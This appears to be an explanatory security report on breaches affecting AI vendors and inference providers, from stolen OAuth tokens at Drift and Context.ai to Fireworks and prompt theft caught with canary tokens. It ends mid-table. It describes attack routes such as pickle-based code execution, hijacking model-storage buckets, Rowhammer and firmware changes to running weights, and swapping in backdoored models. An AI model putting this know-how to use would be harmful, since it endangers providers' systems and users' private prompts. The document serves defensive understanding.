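1. The employee chose to connect the workspace to email, and the browser opened the email provider's own login page. The employee entered a password there and passed a second check, such as a code from a phone. The workspace vendor never saw the password.
2. The email provider showed a list of what the workspace wanted to do, such as read all mail and send mail as the employee. The employee clicked "allow".
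3. The email provider issued two tokens to the workspace vendor. The access token expires quickly, often within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the vendor can use it to get a new access token.
4. The vendor attaches the access token to every later request. The email provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then does what the request asks.

Agarwal, of the security company Averlon, explains that the vendor keeps these tokens on its own servers so it can act for the user. A thief who copies them can make the same requests as the vendor. The email provider does not ask for a password or phone code because the employee already supplied both when granting access. Renewing an expired access token usually also requires a key that identifies the vendor's software, but the vendor stores that key on its servers too.

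According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), OAuth tokens survive password changes, and companies rarely review a grant once someone has approved it. Changing the employee's password may not shut the thief out, so someone has to revoke the token itself.

### Why assistants ask for broad access

An employee might ask an AI assistant about any client, and the vendor cannot predict which one, so the simplest design is to request access to every file and the whole mailbox at the start. An assistant that acts for the user needs further permissions. Context.ai, for example, sold an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could build documents and spreadsheets and perform actions in a user's other applications.

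Convenience also explains why tokens last so long. Parameswaran, the technology chief of the customer-management company Gainsight, writes that when tokens expire often, connections break, users get logged out and automated jobs fail. In November 2025, attackers used old tokens to get into the Salesforce accounts of Gainsight's customers. Investigators examined 285 tokens, including one issued in October 2017, and none was newer than August 2023.

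### The theft from Salesloft's Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads in Salesforce, the system where many of them keep their customer records. Salesloft, which owns Drift, stored the access tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts in Drift's Amazon cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that this made Salesloft's cloud part of the customers' own defences, and that most of them probably never thought of it that way.

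Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded source code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. According to Mandiant's final summary, they also stole secrets kept in environment variables. They then entered Drift's Amazon environment and copied the customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted that Salesloft did not explain how the attackers first got into GitHub. The attackers may have used the stolen secrets to get from GitHub into the Amazon environment, but the published findings do not confirm this.

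According to Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The data covered users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

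Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many lost data. The hackers claimed a higher figure of about 760 Salesforce accounts and 1.5 billion records, which TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* repeats.

One victim, the website security and performance company Cloudflare (2025), found that the attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days they listed the kinds of data it held, counted the records and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August.

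On 20 August, Salesloft revoked the tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce. Its first notice mentioned a "security issue" but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not tell customers that anyone had stolen their tokens. Salesloft also wrongly told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The search company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the email feature had exposed one mailbox.

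Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also took tokens for other services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own software's keys, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel that key themselves.

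Genuine traffic from the Drift chatbot came from a fixed list of internet addresses, so a request that used a working Drift token from any other address was suspect. Many of the attackers' requests came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts.

### Credentials inside the stolen records

Customer records often contain passwords and keys, because people paste them into support requests when something breaks. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted these credentials. After exporting the data, the attackers searched it for Amazon keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large databases. A stolen Salesforce token could therefore give them access to accounts that had never been connected to Drift.

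Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it and found 104 API tokens for its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Its logs show that on 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. That token, possibly taken from an earlier Drift victim, was invalid.

*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) also mentions unusual changes to cloud access keys during the campaign but doesn't identify the accounts. These changes suggest the attackers got further than failed tests, but neither Google nor Salesloft has named a company whose other systems the attackers entered using a credential from the stolen records.

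According to CyberScoop, the hackers told reporters that secrets from the Drift theft had let them into Gainsight, and Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts in the Gainsight case. The age of the tokens makes the hackers' claim doubtful. Parameswaran reports that by late November 2025 only about 23% of the 285 tokens still existed in Gainsight's systems, and that the whole set could have existed there together only around August 2023. Intruders who got in with secrets stolen in August 2025 should have found a newer set. Gainsight's logs go back only one year, though, so nobody has established where the old tokens came from.

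### From Context.ai to Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed a break-in that had started at Context.ai, a company it had no contract with.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that in February 2026 a Context.ai employee who had been looking for Roblox cheats picked up Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords. The stolen passwords included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that this infection let the attackers into Context.ai, partly because its database contains no other infection at the company. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's mentions the infection.

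The two companies' accounts support the rest of the route. Context.ai reported in its *Security Update* (2026) that it found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon environment in March, brought in the security company CrowdStrike and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of its AI Office Suite. Shutting down the environment had not disabled the tokens, because Google would keep accepting them until someone revoked them.

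One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used it to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then got into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel one. Trend Micro suggests a shared login system, passwords found in email or documents, or another connected tool.

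Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. The attacker obtained variables that customers had not marked. Trend Micro notes that variables were unmarked by default, and that one project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, which may include database passwords and keys for model providers. Vercel first said that a limited subset of customers was affected and later found a small number of additional accounts, but it gave no total.

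At least one key may have leaked before Vercel's announcement on 19 April. A customer reported on social media that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This single account does not show that Vercel knew of the break-in then, but it suggests that someone was already handling the stolen keys carelessly.

CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* notes that each company put part of the blame on the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, and Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's settings had apparently let an employee grant broad access. Both can be right, because Context.ai lost the token and Vercel's settings determined how much the token could access.

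### How the two cases differ

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the connection | Customers' administrators | One employee, with a work account |
| Where the tokens were | Drift's Amazon environment | Context.ai's Amazon environment |
| What the tokens opened | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | The employee's Google Workspace account |
| What the attackers reached next | No named victim | Vercel's internal systems and customers' variables |
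| Known scale | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Vercel and an undisclosed number of its customers |

The Drift attackers went directly from Drift into hundreds of its customers' accounts, so a list of those customers would have been a good starting point for finding victims. The Vercel attacker took several steps, starting at Context.ai and going through one employee, to reach people who had probably never heard of Context.ai. A Vercel customer could have checked its own suppliers carefully and still missed it.

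Neither attacker needed to tamper with a model or trick one. The same theft is possible at any vendor that stores tokens, whether or not it uses AI. AI tools increase the potential damage because they give customers a reason to connect more accounts and approve wider permissions.

The Drift pattern recurred in June 2026 at Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking business competitors. The attackers got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never switched off, according to Datadog Security Labs. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* reports that the attackers stole tokens for services including Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and Zoom, copied customer records in bulk and sent extortion emails. More than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that the breach had affected them.

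### What the same access could change

Published reports of the Drift and Vercel breaches describe attackers copying data but do not mention anyone altering a customer's records or sending a message from a customer's account.

The Drift tokens allowed more than reading. Foulger describes intruders sending create and delete commands to Salesforce at two customers of the security company Darktrace. At one, the whole sequence took less than a minute from login. But the intruders appear to have used the commands to start an export job and then remove the evidence, as at Cloudflare, so this does not show that anyone changed a sales record or a support case.

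What an attacker could have written or sent can only be inferred from the permissions. A chatbot like Drift that adds sales leads to Salesforce needs permission to write there, so a thief with its token could probably add false leads. Whether the thief could also edit existing records would depend on the permissions each customer had given Drift. At Vercel, "Allow All" suggests the attacker could have sent email or edited documents as the employee, although neither company has published the list of permissions. Some of the environment variables could also have let the attacker change data in customers' own systems, since a database password often allows writing as well as reading.

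A thief with the workspace vendor's stolen tokens could email Larkfield's accounts team from a real colleague's mailbox and ask them to pay the flood contractor at a new account number. The message would carry a valid DKIM signature because Larkfield's own email service would have sent it. If the grant also covered documents, the thief could put the same number on the shared page of approved suppliers. The model would still be working correctly. The vendor's logs might show nothing, because the thief's requests would go straight to the email and document services.

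## Where can the systems that run a hosted model be attacked?

An attacker with stolen OAuth tokens can get into Larkfield's mailboxes without attacking the model. An attacker who breaks into the inference provider can target the prompts and answers. Attackers have already stolen prompts from three such providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

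What an intruder gains depends on which part of the provider's system they control. The table starts with the parts closest to the internet.

| Part of the system | Does control of it expose prompts? | Does it allow changed answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint, which receives requests | Not usually other people's | Yes, if it also accepts commands for managing models |
| Management console, where staff choose models and settings | Usually | Usually |
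| Serving software, which runs the model | Yes | Yes |
| Model storage, which holds the weights | No, unless loading a stored file can run code | Yes |
| Shared processors and caches | Partly, by testing guesses | Only by corrupting memory |
| Firmware, which starts and controls the hardware | Yes | Yes |

Products differ, and one part often leads to another. A console may hold the credentials for the model storage, for example.

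### Endpoints open to the internet

An endpoint is a network address where a program accepts requests. A commercial provider has to put one on the internet so customers can reach it. The provider's software checks each customer's key before answering, but many other AI servers answer requests from anyone.

Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (Paganini, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, 2026). Only about 2% of them required an HTTP login before the web server would pass on a request.

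Researchers usually make such counts with software that contacts large numbers of internet addresses and recognises AI programs by their replies. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys mapped servers running Ollama's software for open models. Cisco's Talos team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) reports that Talos found just over 1,100 Ollama endpoints, most of them within ten minutes.

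Mysterium's figure does not show how many of the 36,769 endpoints an attacker could exploit. A server without an HTTP login may still require a key for every model request, some owners leave servers open on purpose, and some servers hold nothing worth taking. In the Talos sample, only about 20% of the endpoints were actively hosting models open to unauthorised use. Even known software flaws need checking, and AI-Infra-Guard, the open-source scanner that Yang and colleagues built at Tencent, separates flaws it has verified from those it assumes from a version number and those it only infers.

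A login requirement is also weak evidence of safety. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found 294 that required a key but accepted the public example administrator key, "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains that anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can not only query its models but also delete them, fill the disk with new ones, or create a model with standing instructions of their own. The owner would not notice these changes without checking. None of these commands reveals what other people have typed, so they mainly threaten the model's answers and the service itself. The danger is greater if the model can use tools, and SC Media reports that 48% of the Ollama servers in the SentinelLABS study offered tool calling.

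Yang and colleagues note that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run such servers, so the counts are a poor guide to the inference provider behind Larkfield's assistant. They would matter more if an engineer at the workspace vendor had set up a test server, loaded it with real claims and forgotten about it.

### Management consoles

Staff at a provider use management software to choose which model runs under which name, set the standing instructions and decide what to log. An attacker who takes over this software can usually read prompts by turning on logging, and change answers by pointing an existing name at a different model.

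In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow, a platform for tracking and storing models. Developers download MLflow about 30 million times a month. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the flaw let outsiders make the MLflow server send requests, without logging in, to internal systems they could not reach directly. These included the cloud's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs running on a machine. The damage depends on what those credentials allow. If they allow writing to the model storage, the attacker can replace models.

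Operators sometimes expose their systems to attack by switching off the management login. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that a flaw in the gateway Bifrost let outsiders run commands on servers configured this way, and that a fixed version is available.

Some serious flaws in the systems around a model do not threaten its prompts or answers. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes hundreds of exposed servers where an attacker could crash the program that monitors the graphics chips (GPUs). Operators would be unable to monitor the hardware, but the attacker would not obtain any prompts through the flaw.

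### One flaw in six serving programs

A large model often runs across several chips or machines, and the processes on them exchange data. Several popular serving programs sent this data as Python objects in the pickle format. Loading pickled data can run code contained in it, whether the data comes from a message or a model file, so anyone who could send a message to the receiving process could run code on that machine.

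Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (2025) traced the flaw through six products. The flaw spread partly because programmers copied code between projects. A vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, contained a note that its code came from vLLM.

| Product | Situation in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed |
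| vLLM | Flaw remained in the older engine; the newer default engine did not have it |
| SGLang | Incomplete fix |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No fix |

An attacker first has to reach the connection between the processes, which a careful operator keeps on an internal network. In vLLM, the installation also had to use the older engine on several machines, and the attacker had to control the main machine or interfere with its traffic to the others. An intruder already in one of a provider's machines could use the flaw to spread to the rest.

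Code that runs inside the serving software can read prompts and change answers. Zero data retention would not stop that code from copying prompts as they arrived.

### Replacing a stored model

Someone who can write to a provider's model storage can change future answers by replacing the weights file, even if they cannot read any prompts.

Unit 42 found a way to do this to models on their way into Google's Vertex AI. As Hadad explained in *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), customers upload models with a Google software kit, which first copies the model to an online storage area called a bucket. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the kit made a name from the customer's project ID and the region, so an attacker could predict the name and create the bucket first. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, and the kit checked only that the bucket existed, not who owned it, so it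 sent the model to the attacker.

The attacker needed only their own Google Cloud account and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the victim had let the kit choose the bucket name and the default bucket for that region did not exist yet. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit.

In the researchers' test, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to switch the file, from the start of the upload until Vertex AI read it. An automatic program in the attacker's account detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it after 1.4 seconds.

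The replacement was a pickle file that ran code as soon as Vertex AI's serving system loaded it. The code sent the researchers the credentials of a Google service account. These credentials let them read other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of weights, and list the names of the victim's database tables.

Unit 42 used the access to take credentials and did not change a working model's answers. Code with that access could probably have read incoming requests and altered the replies. An attacker trying to avoid notice could have swapped in a backdoored copy of the victim's model, but would have needed to prepare it in advance. The test model was only 601 bytes, so the timing may differ for a large language model.

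Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating within five days. On 31 March, Google released a version of the kit that adds random characters to the bucket name. A second fix, released on 15 April in version 1.148.0, also checks who owns the bucket. The kit runs on the customer's side, so customers get the fixes only if they update it.

### What other customers of the same provider can learn

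Some providers cache the work their software has done on the beginning of a prompt, so the answer begins sooner when another prompt starts with the same text. If customers share this cache, one of them can send a guess, time the reply, and learn whether somebody else recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services this way and detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers made changes after hearing from the researchers. The method can only confirm guesses and cannot change an answer. An attacker could use it to check whether someone had submitted a particular standard letter, but would have great difficulty reconstructing the details of a Larkfield client's claim.

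An attacker could corrupt a hosted model's weights through shared memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in nearby rows, which the program has no permission to touch. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes such an attack on NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The researchers flipped a single bit in the exponent of one of a model's weights. The exponent sets the scale of a number, so this change can make a small weight enormous. A model damaged in this way is more likely to produce nonsense than a specific output the attacker wants, such as their account number in an invoice summary.

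Two other teams went further in 2026 and flipped bits on two NVIDIA cards to take control of the whole host machine, which would expose prompts as well as answers. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the attack works only if the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can access, is off. It is off by default in the machine's startup settings.

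These memory attacks require running a program on the GPU, so a customer who can only send prompts cannot carry them out. The danger is greater where a cloud company lets several customers run their own code on one GPU. The tests used GPUs with GDDR memory, while most chips that run large commercial models use a different type.

### Firmware and the demonstration of altered weights

Many servers have a management processor, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium discovered that an attacker could plant code in this processor's firmware, and that the code would stay there when the server passed to its next customer. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove the code, because firmware runs below the operating system.

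In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker with this kind of control could change a model's weights while the model was running. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says NVIDIA took part in the demonstration. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the researchers made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and that an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said an attacker could make such a change in under a minute without users noticing.

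The demonstration begins with a compromised machine, so it shows what an attacker could do after getting in but not how hard it is to get in. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the machine's ordinary software, such as the operating system and graphics drivers. News coverage can make the attack sound more exotic than it has to be, as in the headline of Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

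Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, reached a similar result without altering firmware. In their laboratory at the security company Stealthium, a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. Such an attack would leave the stored file unchanged, so its hash would still match the developer's. Stealthium and Eclypsium both sell protection against these attacks, although 何 reports that two independent hardware specialists endorsed Eclypsium's findings.

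NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Those protections work only if operators turn them on, and given the IOMMU's default setting, some probably have not.

An attacker who controls a machine's operating system can read every prompt and edit every answer. If the attacker alters the model's weights in memory instead, the model itself produces the false answers, and an investigator looking for edited text would not find any. An attacker whose code is in the firmware can return even after the provider has found the break-in, wiped the disks and reinstalled everything.

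## What have breaches of AI hosting companies shown?

The intruders who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 had the company's own credentials, so they didn't need to alter firmware or flip bits in a chip's memory. Fireworks supplied Notion and runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Three of those customers have published accounts of what happened to them, so the break-in is unusually well documented.

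### Two break-ins in one month

Fireworks described the attack in bulletins on 9 October and 9 November. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) both summarise them. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached environment variables that customers used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The variables contained keys and tokens belonging to a limited number of customers. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic (the prompts and answers passing through its servers).

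The second break-in began on 23 October, when, as Greig reports, criminals attacked one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. The next day the intruder went through that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. According to 杨, Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

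If this happened to the provider behind Larkfield's assistant, the attack would start three contracts away from Larkfield, at a company that rents machines to the provider.

| What the intruder reached | Whose it was |
|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and creation dates of items stored at Fireworks | Customers |
| Billing addresses, invoices, balances and records of use, but no card numbers | Customers |
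| Keys and other secrets | A limited set of customers |
| Datasets, or parts of them | A limited set of customers |
| Incomplete model weights | A limited set of customers |

David and 杨 both took the detail about incomplete weights from the November bulletin, so its source is Fireworks' own admission. "Incomplete" could mean a model still in training or part of a finished file. Either way, a customer that had trained a model on its own data could lose a trade secret. Neither summary mentions a change to any customer's model.

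Fireworks disclosed much larger losses in its November bulletin than in its October one. The October bulletin may have been accurate when it was published, because the second break-in came two weeks later. By mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the intruder first got the credentials.

### How the break-in reached Notion

Notion used Fireworks for two jobs. One was ordinary inference, running open models that answered requests inside Notion's product. The other was a feature called Insights, which classified chats with Notion's assistant so that customers could see how they were using AI. Notion (2026) published this timeline:

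| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be made-up test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may also have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intruders reached and gives Notion a copy |
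| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Notion cut the connection by the morning after the first warning, but by then ten days had passed since the second break-in. Deleting the data could not remove any copies the intruders had made. Notion also depended on Fireworks to find out what had been taken, and could not analyse the chats until Fireworks supplied them on 8 November.

The data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Arghire (2026) also reports, in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, that for most of these workspaces, nothing attached to the transcripts identified the author or the workspace. The transcripts left out the results of tool calls, so a file that the assistant had opened would not appear in full.

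Removing the labels gives limited protection, because a chat's contents can identify people. A Larkfield transcript might name the client, the flooded shop and the settlement figure. Notion advised affected customers to treat the chats as exposed and to replace any password or key typed into one.

According to 杨, Fireworks applies zero data retention to its inference service by default and has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from it. This is compatible with the loss of Notion's chats, because the exposed transcripts came from Insights. A provider has to keep a customer's dataset on its machines at least until it finishes analyzing it. A promise to delete inference requests would not normally cover that dataset, and the 12 November version of Notion's advisory does not mention such a promise.

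### How a read-only key led to tampered software

The code editor Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing agent traces, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. The key could only read the bucket, so an attacker could not have used it to poison the training data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what happened instead:

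1. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the traces.
2. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of the outside services that Cursor used. There they found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server from which Cursor's users download extensions.

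The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Open VSX, the public marketplace from which Cursor gets its extensions, never carried them, so checking the extension there would have revealed nothing wrong.

This is the clearest case so far of theft from an inference provider leading to tampering elsewhere. The original key had no permission to change anything. The damage came from passwords left in the data, as with the support cases in the Drift theft, but this attacker also altered software that programmers run. The attacker never reached the separate system Cursor uses to ship its own editor.

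On 7 October, an attacker used an AI vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. David notes that Uber's alerts did not fire, perhaps because the login looked like the vendor's normal activity. The vendor told Uber about the breach on 9 October, more than three weeks before Fireworks first contacted Notion.

Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, an AI hosting company, but none of the public statements confirms that the same intruder was behind all three.

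### Why criminals want access to models

Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Wiz saw signs of this practice, called LLMjacking, after the October attack on LiteLLM. A thief can make money from a working key immediately by reselling the access cheaply through an illicit gateway.

Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, published a report on the trade in early November. Greig quotes their finding that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and that some organisations had run up $1 million before shutting the thieves out. Mandiant had handled cases at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

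This motive explains why the Fireworks intruder went after secrets in evaluation jobs. It also gives some reason to expect theft rather than altered answers, because a reseller earns money only while the stolen access keeps working, and a customer who notices strange answers may investigate. But the break-in specialists can sell to anyone, including a buyer who wants to redirect invoice payments. The attack on Cursor's users shows that data stolen from an inference provider can also be used to spread malware.

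### How planted secrets revealed three more breaches

Fireworks noticed its own break-in, but three other inference providers learned of theirs only from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the study that uncovered these three breaches. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens to widely used AI services. The tokens included Amazon cloud keys, passwords, web links and server names (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026).

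The method relies on using each secret only once. Suppose a researcher creates a new Amazon key for an empty account and includes it in one prompt, sent to one provider at 14:05 on a Tuesday. Nobody else has any way of learning that key, so if someone tries it on Thursday, the researcher knows that a person or program obtained the text of that prompt, and which provider received it and when. If the request passed through several companies, the researcher has to compare results from different routes to work out which company leaked it.

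The earliest of the three breaches dates to mid-July. In the largest, the intruder took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The Hacker News reports that some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The intruder must therefore have been copying traffic near where it entered the provider's systems. Checking the model or the software that runs it would not have revealed the theft.

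The thief tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to keep access by adding new users. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, which fits the trade that Google described. The same attacker appears to have broken into two of the three providers, because one rented server used secrets planted at both.

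All of this involved bait that Dragos had planted in AI prompts, but the providers were also processing real customers' requests at the time. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

### What a planted secret cannot detect

Someone who reads a canary token is detected only if they use it. A thief who searched a million stolen prompts for insurance claims would have no reason to try an Amazon key, and neither would one who recognised the key as bait. Three is therefore a minimum, and a provider whose canaries were never used may still have leaked prompts.

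People can also use the contents of a prompt weeks after it was sent, so a test that ends after one week can miss this. In one case, someone posted a planted link from a prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

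An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key because security software often opens links automatically to check for malware, and can do so without anyone reading the prompt. No ordinary process takes a private cloud key from a customer's prompt and tries to log in with it.

Most importantly for Larkfield, a canary token is part of the prompt and cannot be used to detect changes to the answer. An intruder who replaced the contractor's account number in every invoice summary, but never used any of the keys, would not trigger one.

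### Resellers and hidden middlemen

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Dragos found an online marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller offering to run the model. A seller who turns on request logging can keep every prompt they receive. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals working from home. One, using a Mac on a French broadband connection, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in.

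The same Mac tested several planted Amazon keys. Dragos had sent one through a router that had no declared connection to the marketplace. The router's operator was forwarding some customers' requests to the marketplace for processing without telling them, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the researchers traced about 2,000 routes, they found several hundred machines they could not identify.

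These sellers resemble the small routers that Liu and colleagues tested, and the workspace vendor behind Larkfield's assistant would probably never choose one deliberately. The forwarding matters more, because even a vendor that carefully chose a respectable router could have had its customers' prompts processed in a stranger's home.

Prompts also reached a model's maker. Dragos describes an unnamed Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. This also happened when the prompts went to American companies that resell those models. A program on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts sent to that lab's models.

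*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation of similar behaviour that the Chinese developer MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and opened some of them automatically. The company has deleted the links and switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had gone to third parties. Dragos named no lab, so the two accounts may concern different companies.

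The problem extended beyond Chinese firms. One large American provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### Why zero data retention failed

Many of these prompts should not have been stored. At two of the three breached providers, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. The unnamed Chinese lab opened links from about two thirds of the requests marked for either zero retention or no data collection.

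When a customer turns on the zero-retention setting in OpenRouter, the router sends their requests only to providers that qualify for zero retention. The setting can't control what the providers' machines do with those requests. If a provider forwards a request to another company, that company may never have promised not to retain it.

The Dragos findings and the Notion case point to four separate ways for it to fail:

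- An intruder copies requests as they arrive, before the provider has deleted anything. The rejected requests in the largest breach show that this happens, and it can defeat a provider that keeps its promise perfectly.
- The provider keeps the text after all. This could be a deliberate breach of the promise, or an oversight such as MiniMax's security log, which recorded links from requests marked for zero retention.
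- A middleman that the customer doesn't know about keeps a copy.
- The text reaches the provider by a route that the promise does not cover, as Notion's transcripts probably did.

Published accounts do not establish whether the intruders who stole the marked requests from the two providers copied live traffic or found text that the providers should have deleted. The difference matters to a customer choosing a supplier, because only the second would mean that the provider broke its promise to delete the text.

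A provider's promise not to keep prompts is still worth having. The intruder in the largest breach took Dragos's requests during a few short periods in late October, and a provider that also kept months of old prompts could have lost them all in one theft.

On OpenRouter, refusing to let providers train on prompts does not exclude providers that only store them. Customers have to exclude those through a separate setting, which allows storage by default.

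### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. Researchers had flagged some of the providers involved, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of services that leaked. The company notified the customers it thought might be affected and reported that the research had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

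It is tempting to assume that OpenRouter removed the three providers that Dragos found breached, but nothing published confirms this. Three different lists happen to contain three companies:

| List | Companies named | Basis for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Providers Dragos found breached | None | Someone used secrets planted in prompts sent to them |
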